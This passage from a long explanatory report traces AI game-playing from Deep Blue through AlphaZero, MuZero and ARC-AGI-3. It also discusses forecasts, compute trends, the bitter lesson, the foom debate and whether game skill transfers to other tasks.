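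Some of the exaggeration came from newspapers and magazines, which called ENIAC a brain in 1946 and later made grand claims about AI when they covered Deep Blue. Canaan and colleagues found no such claims in the Deep Blue team's own paper.

### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod justified his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the drosophila, or fruit fly, of AI. Geneticists learned a great deal from fruit flies because the flies are simple and easy to breed. Ensmenger argues that the comparison fits in a way Kronrod didn't intend. Studying fruit flies led geneticists towards questions that suited the fly, such as how parents pass on traits, and away from others, such as how embryos develop. He argues that chess similarly led AI researchers towards deep search.

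Shannon preferred a selective program that examined only promising moves, as people do. But the simpler method of searching nearly everything with minimax was easy to write, worked despite mistakes in the code, and played better on faster computers. One version from 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Chess also had ratings and tournaments, so researchers could demonstrate progress each year when other parts of AI had little progress to report. After a minimax program won the American computer championships in the early 1970s, most programmers abandoned the selective approach.

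Programs became far stronger, but Ensmenger argues that they contributed little to theories of computing or human thought. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had made the same complaint. In *Chess Match (11)*, Battles (2010) quotes him as saying it was as if geneticists had "organized fruit fly races" and bred flies to win them.

Ensmenger's evidence is strong for computer chess but weaker for AI as a whole. He mentions expert systems and statistical methods, which researchers developed without relying on deep search. Work on other games also encouraged different methods. Temporal-difference learning, for example, grew out of work on checkers, and DeepMind used a more elaborate form of it in AlphaStar. Ensmenger noted in 2011 that some researchers hoped Go would encourage more general methods because deep search worked badly there, and AlphaGo soon gave that hope some support.

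Defenders of game research reply that its methods are useful elsewhere even if the programs aren't. Vinyals and colleagues argue, for example, that AlphaStar's learning algorithm could work on any reinforcement learning problem, and that similar methods might help with self-driving cars and robots. They didn't test it on either, so this was only a reasonable hope. The reply is more convincing for learning methods than for Deep Blue's chess chips, which had few other uses. Dr. Dobb's defended chess as the fruit fly of AI more modestly, by pointing to chess ratings, as Michie had. McCarthy could have accepted that ratings were useful and still objected to what they measured.

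### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described what is now called the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is an example. In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". By 1996 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was saying that he used to think chess required thought, but now realised it didn't.

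It is sometimes fair to lower one's opinion of a task. If people believe that playing good chess requires general intelligence, and a machine that can do nothing else then plays it well, they should drop the belief. People shift the standard unfairly when they keep the same claim but demand more proof after a machine has met their original test. It helps to ask whether they would make the same objection to a person.

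People were clearly right to stop treating arithmetic as a sign of intelligence, because ENIAC was superhuman at it without being generally intelligent. The objections to the win by Samuel's checkers program over Nealey were not an example of the AI effect, because Nealey was a weaker player than IBM had claimed.

Most complaints about AlphaStar and Dota 2 were fair too. DeepMind had claimed that AlphaStar made better decisions, so critics could reasonably ask whether it had won through speed. Dota 2 players wanted to see a win with all the heroes because that is the game professionals play. A critic who then demanded that the program use a robot hand on a keyboard would be changing the standard, since dexterity has little to do with strategy.

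Deep Blue is harder to classify. Hofstadter compared its play to flying without flapping wings and concluded that a machine could bypass deep thinking. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite. Sturtevant quotes him as saying that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies. Neither disputed how the machine worked. Hofstadter was right that its success didn't demonstrate human-like thought, but anyone who had defined thinking about chess as choosing good moves would have to accept McDermott's point.

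The reaction to AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee comes closer to an unfair shift. Canaan and colleagues describe one expert who considered the move creative and another, Jerry Kaplan, who credited clever programming. Few people would call a professional's move uncreative just because the player had a good teacher. Opinion could also shift in the machine's favour. After Deep Blue lost its first game to Kasparov in 1997 and won the second, an article in the *Weekly Standard* dismissed its play in the first as mere calculation and praised its play in the second as brilliant and creative.

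## How fast machines passed human players, and what forecasters expected

Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner level to better than any person. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot went from struggling against a weak player to beating professionals in three months. Part of that difference is real, and part comes from how people measured progress and how much computing power was added at once.

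### Time to cross the human range

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, estimated how long programs took to get from beginner to superhuman at several games. The table combines its dates for the first programs with later results. The figures in brackets are years since the previous stage.

| Game | First program | Competent amateur | Level with champions | Far beyond champions |
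|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1951 | About 1959 (8) | 1994 (35) | 2007, proof of a draw (13) |
| Chess | 1957 | About 1970 (13) | 1997 (27) | 2007, Rybka wins a pawn down (10) |
| Go | 1968 | By 2011 (43 at most) | 2016 (5 or more) | October 2017 (1 to 2) |
| Backgammon | 1970s | 1979 (under 10) | 1993 (14) | Unclear |
| StarCraft | 1998 | Unclear | 2018, with loose limits on speed | Not by 2019 |
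| Dota 2, one-on-one | March 2017 | June 2017 (3 months) | August 2017 (2 months) | Not shown |
| Dota 2, five-on-five, few heroes | By May 2018 | June 2018 (1 month) | April 2019 (10 months) | Not shown |

Several of these dates are approximate. Chess programs reached the level of a competent amateur around 1970 if they improved steadily from about 800 Elo in 1957 to about 2,000 in 1980, since they would have passed the average player's rating of 1,500 around then. In Go, the program Zen held a strong amateur grade, 5 dan, by 2011, but programs may have been competent some years earlier.

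When machines became superhuman is also debatable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives checkers about 38 years from beginner to superhuman, ending with Chinook's 1994 title, which rested on six draws with Tinsley. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives chess 49 years, ending in 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on a Swedish rating list and Kasparov's rating was 2,851. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives StarCraft about 21 years, but only to a high professional level.

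*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go, ending in 2017. AlphaGo's three wins over Ke Jie in May 2017 didn't prove that it was the better player, but the October version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should have been able to win more than half. This assumes, as Elo ratings do, that results between programs carry over to games against people.

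The starting point is harder to date for poker and Stratego. In two-player no-limit poker, Claudico lost to professionals about two years before Libratus won clearly. In Stratego, Ataraxos beat Niemeijer three years after DeepNash was announced.

The times for Dota 2 are short partly because of the date from which they are measured. The game had included scripted computer opponents for years, and OpenAI began with learning methods that other researchers had spent decades developing. The times therefore don't show that a new game now takes only months when there is no earlier work to build on.

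### Steady chess and sudden Go

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. At that rate, each year's best program would score about 57% against the previous year's.

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program, the first to play complete games | 800 |
| 1980 | Best programs | 2,000 |
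| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation, on a 4 MHz processor | 1,631 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 |
| 2020 | Top of the Swedish list | 3,558 |

The apparent drop in 1984 comes from switching to the Swedish list, whose programs ran on modest hardware. On that list, the top rating rose by about 58 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year from then to 2020. The pace changed little after programs overtook the best human. The 1957 figure is the least reliable, because AI Impacts took it from a graph and couldn't find the original source.

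Chess progress was less smooth over shorter periods. Grace found that nearly all the gain between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump around 2008, when Rybka 3 appeared. The jump looked even bigger on the Swedish list because the testers moved to faster computers at the same time, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points.

Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, according to Grace, but this progress was uneven too. In a series of challenge matches against young players in training, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't fall at all in another three years.

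In 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap. At an improvement of one stone a year, programs would have played him evenly around 2017. Ishida was past his 1970s peak, so the trend implied a later date for the world's top players, though one game is weak evidence. AlphaGo was probably several years ahead of that trend, but not decades.

The pace after AlphaGo reached the top was much more unusual. Five months after the match with Ke, DeepMind announced a score of 89–11, which corresponds to a gain of about 360 Elo points, or seven years of progress at the rate seen in chess. Games between related programs can exaggerate such a gain, but probably not enough to explain the difference from chess.

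### Why progress looks gradual or sudden

Chess programmers met at tournaments every year and later had public rating lists, so anyone could watch the programs improve. DeepMind tested AlphaGo privately, and the public learned of its win over Fan Hui three months later. OpenAI's internal ratings for its one-on-one Dota 2 bot rose in nearly a straight line for months, but spectators saw only the match with Dendi.

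Funding can also increase suddenly. Grace noted in 2013 that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in October 2015. That is about nine doublings. The extra hardware alone could have added up to 900 Elo points if each doubling added roughly 100, as Grace reports for earlier Go programs, though the gain per doubling shrinks as programs get stronger.

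However, hardware can't explain all of AlphaGo's lead. DeepMind reported that a version running on one machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

How long a machine takes to pass human players also depends on how widely their skill varies. At 50 points a year, a chess program would take more than 40 years to go from an 800-point beginner's level to the highest human rating, 2,882, but less than eight to get there from a typical grandmaster's 2,500. The semi-professional who tested OpenAI's one-on-one bot was about 150 points behind the best one-on-one player he knew, and the bot gained about 70 points in one day during the tournament. A program improving that fast can go from the level of a good player to that of the best between one match and the next.

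The same progress can look fast or slow depending on the scale used to measure it. Grace points out that if a chess program's speed doubles repeatedly, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises roughly in a straight line.

### Better hardware or better methods

Grace attributed about half of the progress in both chess and Go to hardware, with a wide margin of error. A rough calculation for chess gives a similar share. Chess programmers commonly estimate that doubling a processor's speed adds about 60 Elo points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware contributes 30 of the 50 points that chess programs gain each year.

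A more direct method is to give an old program more computing time and measure how much this reduces a newer program's lead. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with versions of the engine Stockfish in 100-game runs. It attributes 189 Elo points to compute, which is 50% of the total gain if that gain is 379 points, or 30% if it is 631. The games were fast, so the result might not hold at tournament speed.

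OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level at Go a year later with an eighth of the compute. That is a very large improvement in method, but one year is too short to establish a trend.

None of these estimates separates the two causes completely, because new methods often depend on new hardware. A program that relies on a large neural network might have played badly on a 1990s computer, or not run at all. Designers can also buy more machines instead of waiting for better ones. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of chess, Go and three scientific and industrial fields, found that designers had spent heavily to increase computing power faster than hardware improved.

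OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, and AlphaGo Zero had used the most. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable.

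Growth in training compute did slow down. At the 2018 rate, the compute used in the largest run should have grown more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, but GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's run had been unusually large for its time, so a trend line ending there was bound to look steep. Researchers with larger datasets later estimated that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, still much faster than the roughly two-year doubling time typical before 2012.

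### The record of forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted in a 1958 paper that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. In 1968, David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match by 1978. Levy won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought.

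Forecasts about Go, by contrast, tended to predict the machines' win too late. After Deep Blue's win at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that it would take another ten years.

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones, and published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The table uses the dates by which the typical respondent thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

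| Forecast | Outcome | Machines were |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: chess champion by 1968 | Deep Blue won in 1997 | About 30 years late |
| Bellman, 1965: checkers decidable by 1975 | Proof in 2007 | About 30 years late |
| Levy, 1968: no program beats him by 1978 | He won the bet | As forecast |
| Hut, 1997: a century or more for Go | AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 | About 80 years early |
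| Coulom, 2014: ten years for Go | The same match | About 8 years early |
| 2016 survey: good enough to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, though not in a tournament | Roughly on time |
| 2016 survey: best at new levels of Angry Birds by about 2019 | Programs still trailed the best people | Late |
| 2016 survey: level with the best at StarCraft II, from screen images, by about 2022 | No known success by then | Late |
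| 2016 survey: better than professional testers at all Atari games by about 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games in 2020 | About 5 years early |

Machines were later than forecast four times, earlier three times and roughly on schedule twice. People remember spectacular misses like Simon and Newell's and forget sensible guesses, so these counts don't give an error rate. The survey is better evidence because the researchers answered a fixed list of questions, and some of their forecasts were too early and others too late. Another question was when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The typical answer was more than a decade away, so that forecast isn't due yet.

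Forecasters did better once they had seen a strong program. After the Fan Hui result, an expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) thought it "quite likely that superhuman Go play is within reach". Just before the match with Lee, forecasters on the sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning.

Extending simple trends would also have been more accurate than most of the expert guesses. The best chess programs were rated about 2,000 in 1980, so a gain of 50 points a year would have brought them to Kasparov's later rating of 2,851 in 1997. Deep Blue beat him that year, and a program passed him on the Swedish list nine years later. This comparison benefits from hindsight, because nobody in 1980 knew that the trend would last, and Simon and Newell had no trend to extend.

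### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew on this history to argue that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He named two such general methods, search and learning.

Sutton argues that computing power hardly changes during a research project of a few years, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. Over a longer period, however, computation becomes far cheaper. The built-in knowledge then makes the program more complicated and harder to scale, and a simpler rival overtakes it. He found the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

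AlphaGo Zero is Sutton's best example among the games, since it stopped learning from human games and became stronger. Deep Blue is a weaker example because it relied on a great deal of grandmasters' knowledge as well as the massive search that Sutton credits for its win. Chinook's builders got better results from tuning by hand than from automatic tuning, though this fits Sutton's view that human knowledge helps in the short term.

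The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, but in different places. People design image-recognition networks to identify an object anywhere in a picture, choose the training method, and label the examples. He mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign, an error no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

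Brooks also objected to the resources required. Chips were improving more slowly, training had become too expensive for most universities, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including the human work.

The games support Brooks's point about human ingenuity. OpenAI's engineers chose the one-on-one bot's items and many of its rewards, and a better design let Rerun beat OpenAI Five with less training compute. Ataraxos played at a higher level than DeepNash at a tiny fraction of the cost. But the programs also fit Sutton's claim that learning and search are the methods that scale, since all of them learned through self-play and Ataraxos added search.

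Brooks's complaint about labelled examples applies less to games, where the rules let a program generate its own training data. His point about cost has held up better. Companies kept increasing training compute after 2019, but largely by spending more.

Sutton was mostly right about which kinds of methods would win at games. That doesn't mean more compute is the best way to improve a particular program, and Ataraxos is a strong counterexample.

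### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that later published Grace's 2013 study, debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could improve fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. They called this "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many organisations, each adding specialised knowledge and components.

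Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate with Hanson. The program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. One laboratory had built it with a simple design, whereas Hanson's view implied that such a system would need parts from a whole industry. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any person. This had happened without an AI improving its own design, the process Yudkowsky had expected to cause the fastest gains.

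He conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play. But he thought that if even a fully general AI had to improve slowly, one field at a time and with parts from many companies, a less general program should not have improved the way AlphaGo Zero did.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about abilities as broad as the whole economy. Programmers had long had simple tools that were superhuman at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected a general AI to do the same, so he learned little from the discovery of another good tool. In *How Different AGI Software*, written after earlier progress in Go, he had already accepted that a small team can sometimes make a large advance, but he thought such advances were rare and that most value came from many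 small ones.

Yudkowsky's account of the speed is partly right. The gain after October 2015 was extraordinary, but Go programs had already been improving by about a stone a year for decades. DeepMind's lead was also short, since free programs of the same type appeared in 2017. But their developers could use DeepMind's published method, so the lead might have lasted longer if the company had kept the method secret.

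AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that one well-funded group can leap ahead in a narrow field with a simple design. It is much weaker evidence about Hanson's main claim, because Go requires none of the variety that he thought would make a general system complicated. He said the best evidence would be how complex broad systems were once they existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took up that question a few years later in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 repeated the pattern, because a simple standard network with a lot of compute beat many specialised programs. Those models cover far more tasks than AlphaGo Zero, so they are stronger evidence against Hanson's view that breadth requires complexity. They give much weaker support to the idea of a runaway leader, since several companies soon built similar models.

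## Whether skill at one game carried over to other tasks

A game program can be useful beyond its game if the trained player is good at something else, or if its builders can reuse the training method for a new player or the engineering, such as software that runs thousands of games at once. Deep Blue left little that was useful for anything else. Its chips and evaluation function worked only for chess, so it couldn't have played checkers. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that neither the machine nor what its builders had learned carried over to anything except similar board games.

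### One method for many Atari games

In 2013 DeepMind applied one learning method to seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The researchers gave the program the picture on the screen, the score, the available actions and a signal when the game ended, but they didn't label anything on the screen (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013).

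The network took in the last four frames, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For each possible action it produced a number, Q, which estimated the future reward if the program took that action and played well afterwards. The program usually chose the action with the highest Q, but sometimes acted at random to discover new possibilities. Like TD-Gammon, it corrected each estimate with a later one:

target for Q = reward + γ × (highest Q at the next step)

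Here γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, moving the bat left in Breakout earns no immediate reward, and the best next action has a Q of 3, then the target is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. If the network estimated 2.5, training would adjust its weights to bring the estimate closer to 2.97. If the move also earned a reward of 1, the target would be 3.97.

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training a network on them in order works poorly. The program therefore stored its last million frames of experience and trained on random samples from them.

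The last column of the table puts the seven games on one scale, where random play scores 0% and the human expert 100%.

| Game | Random play | Program | Human expert | Program on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
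| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The expert had played each game for only about two hours, so even a score of 560% doesn't show that the program was superhuman. Mnih and colleagues thought the last three games were harder because they require a long-term strategy. In 2015 DeepMind reported that an improved program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games.

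The program used the same settings for all seven games in 2013, except that it processed every third frame of Space Invaders instead of every fourth. The team made this change because the game's lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible to the program when it processed only every fourth frame.

The same training method could be used for different games, but each game still needed its own training run. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for one Atari game could not play another well.

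### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero's method included a few assumptions that suited Go. For example, a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, so DeepMind could turn each training position into eight. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forwards.

AlphaZero dropped such assumptions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The network predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can be drawn. The team supplied each game's rules and kept nearly all other settings the same.

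AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading program for each game:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

The chess score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The conditions probably favoured AlphaZero somewhat, since Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and couldn't save time for difficult moves. But AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better at choosing which moves to examine. This is closer to the selective search Shannon had wanted.

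Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. During those hours, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games, which would have taken one chip more than two years. DeepMind also had to train a separate copy for each game, so the copy trained on chess could not have played shogi.

AlphaZero looked ahead by applying the rules of the game, which is impossible if nobody can write the rules down exactly. MuZero instead learned to predict the consequences of its moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions:

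1. **Representation** turns the board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
2. **Dynamics** takes a hidden state and a possible action, then predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. **Prediction** takes a hidden state and estimates which actions are promising and how well the game will go.

MuZero ran a tree search through these hidden states instead of real positions. In training, it predicted five steps ahead, then compared its predictions with the rewards and results that followed and with the moves its search had ranked highest. A hidden state didn't have to resemble a board and could omit anything that didn't affect those predictions.

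The MuZero paper says that the program mastered the board games "without any knowledge of the game rules". According to its appendix, though, MuZero received a list of the legal moves in the current position, and the game determined when play ended and who had won. MuZero lacked the rules only when it was looking ahead to later positions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on the scale used above. Looking further ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned predictions were less accurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not apply the method to games with hidden information, such as poker.

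MuZero again needed a separate training run for each game. In Atari it used 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. A version designed to learn from less experience reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. That is still hundreds of times the two hours of practice the human expert had in 2013.

### Uses outside games

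In 2019 Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind has since applied AlphaZero's method to a problem in mathematics. In 2022 it used a version called AlphaTensor to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. Using his method twice, one can multiply two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, although it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

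Anyone can check this result by multiplying out the formulas, so it doesn't depend on luck as a short match does. But researchers first had to turn the problem into a one-player game, with legal moves and a score that rewarded finishing in fewer moves. They also had to train a new network, because skill at Go didn't help.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites a study that applied MuZero to a more practical task, video compression, in which a program must decide how much data to use for each part of a video.

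In 2018 OpenAI used the large-scale training system it had built for Dota 2 to train a neural network to turn a block to a requested position with a robot hand. The network learned through proximal policy optimization, entirely in simulation, and then controlled a real five-fingered hand.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) attributes this success partly to random changes in the simulator, large-scale training and a network with memory. OpenAI Five used all three. Random changes to a hero's speed prepared the Dota 2 bots for unfamiliar opponents, and random changes to the simulated physics prepared the hand for the real world, which no simulator matches exactly. But the hand's network learned nothing from Dota 2 itself. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that OpenAI later trained a hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

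### Games that require eyes and hands

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, has to track a ball and hit it back, whereas AlphaZero was given exact positions and never had to physically move a piece. In results announced in April 2026, Ace beat elite players in three of five matches and lost both of its matches against professionals. A player equal to the elite opponents would win at least three of five matches half the time, so Ace seems to be competitive with elite players, but nothing suggests that it is superhuman.

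In November 2025 Musk proposed that Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. The model would view the screen only through a camera, and could react and click no faster than a person. These limits would address several complaints about the Dota 2 and StarCraft matches. No such match is known to have taken place by early October 2026.

Grok is a general-purpose language model, so a win would also show that a program could play a professional video game without being built only for it.

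### Language models at chess

Language models learn mainly from text and can attempt almost any game described to them, but at chess they have been far weaker than dedicated engines. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, held a knockout chess tournament for eight language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Kimi K2 lost all four games of its first match because it kept proposing illegal moves.

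Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200, some 2,400 points below Stockfish. With a gap that large, Stockfish would win every game in any realistic match. The gap implies that o3 would score about one point in a million games, though neither rating is precise enough to support that figure.

The 2025 models are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed the video game Pokémon FireRed, which takes many hours and requires keeping track of long-term goals. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but the model wasn't competing against a strong player or a specialised program.

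### Chollet's argument

A chess engine is much better at chess than a language model, but few people would call it more intelligent. Chollet's explanation is that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned how, and could use the same learning ability on many other tasks. A machine's skill doesn't support that conclusion, because its builders can produce the skill by supplying knowledge or training data.

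He illustrates this with a program that stores a huge number of situations, each with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. With enough examples it could play any video game well, but it could barely handle anything unlike what it had stored. Adding more examples would improve its play without improving its ability to learn.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison must account for what the system already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. In Chollet's view, this also changes how to see the AI effect, because people who denied that a chess program was thinking were right: the intelligence belonged to the researchers who wrote it.

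The game programs mostly fit Chollet's argument. OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of play and still struggled to learn new heroes. Chollet also says that players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. At least one team did, but very few teams won even one game.

Chollet's claim that this kind of work has little or nothing to do with generality is less convincing. AlphaZero learned three games with almost the same settings, and MuZero learned dozens more and could plan without being given the rules. The more efficient version of MuZero needed only a hundredth of the experience, which is progress by Chollet's own measure.

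Other papers question the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test based on the definition may measure only skill at one class of puzzle.

### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of this kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its latest test, a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games that the foundation designed to be unlike existing games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing a few keys, clicking or both. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private so that developers can't train on them.

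Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that people can solve every game therefore means only that some people can solve each one. Many people would fail at some of the games.

A level's score depends on the number of actions a program needs compared with a fairly good human player:

score = (human actions / program's actions)²

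If the person needs 10 actions and the program needs 20, the program scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A program could score 63% overall by finishing every level but using 26% more actions than the person on each, so a 63% total doesn't mean that it solved 63% of the games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
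| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's context management | 99.9% |

(The March scores come from a revised table. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score at release as 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.)

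The last two scores in the table come from the same model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The provider's set-up preserves the model's reasoning from one action to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's set-up even with its reasoning setting at "none".

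TNW's headline goes too far, though. Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same standard set-up, so the model had clearly improved. Better memory helped Sol too, but it reached only 38.3% with similar settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. (OpenAI's title claims that the settings tripled its scores, which doesn't match a rise from 7.8% to 38.3%, so those two figures may cover different games.)

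It also seems fair to let a program remember its own reasoning, since people do. Chollet accepted settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for the test. He objected to software that contains knowledge of the test, and the foundation found evidence to support his objection. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another when it used software that researchers had built around a few of the public games. The researchers' work had produced skill at the first game that did not carry over to the second, much as Chollet's argument predicts.

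Training on similar puzzles can also raise a model's score on a test, and this is harder to detect. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in one of their puzzles without being told the code. Claude Opus 5 is the first model Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved far less on a private set of puzzle games called Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor when one of those games combined rules in an unusual way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having trained on similar puzzles, but don't prove it.

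Even so, Astra differs from the earlier game programs in that the trained player itself carried its skill over to new games. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in games it had presumably never seen. AlphaZero's chess player couldn't have played those games at all.

It is harder to say whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes within each game, so it leaves out the enormous amount of text and other data used in training. People also bring years of experience to the test, but they have read far less text than a language model has. Chollet's definition requires a comparison that includes this earlier experience, so an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't enough to make it.
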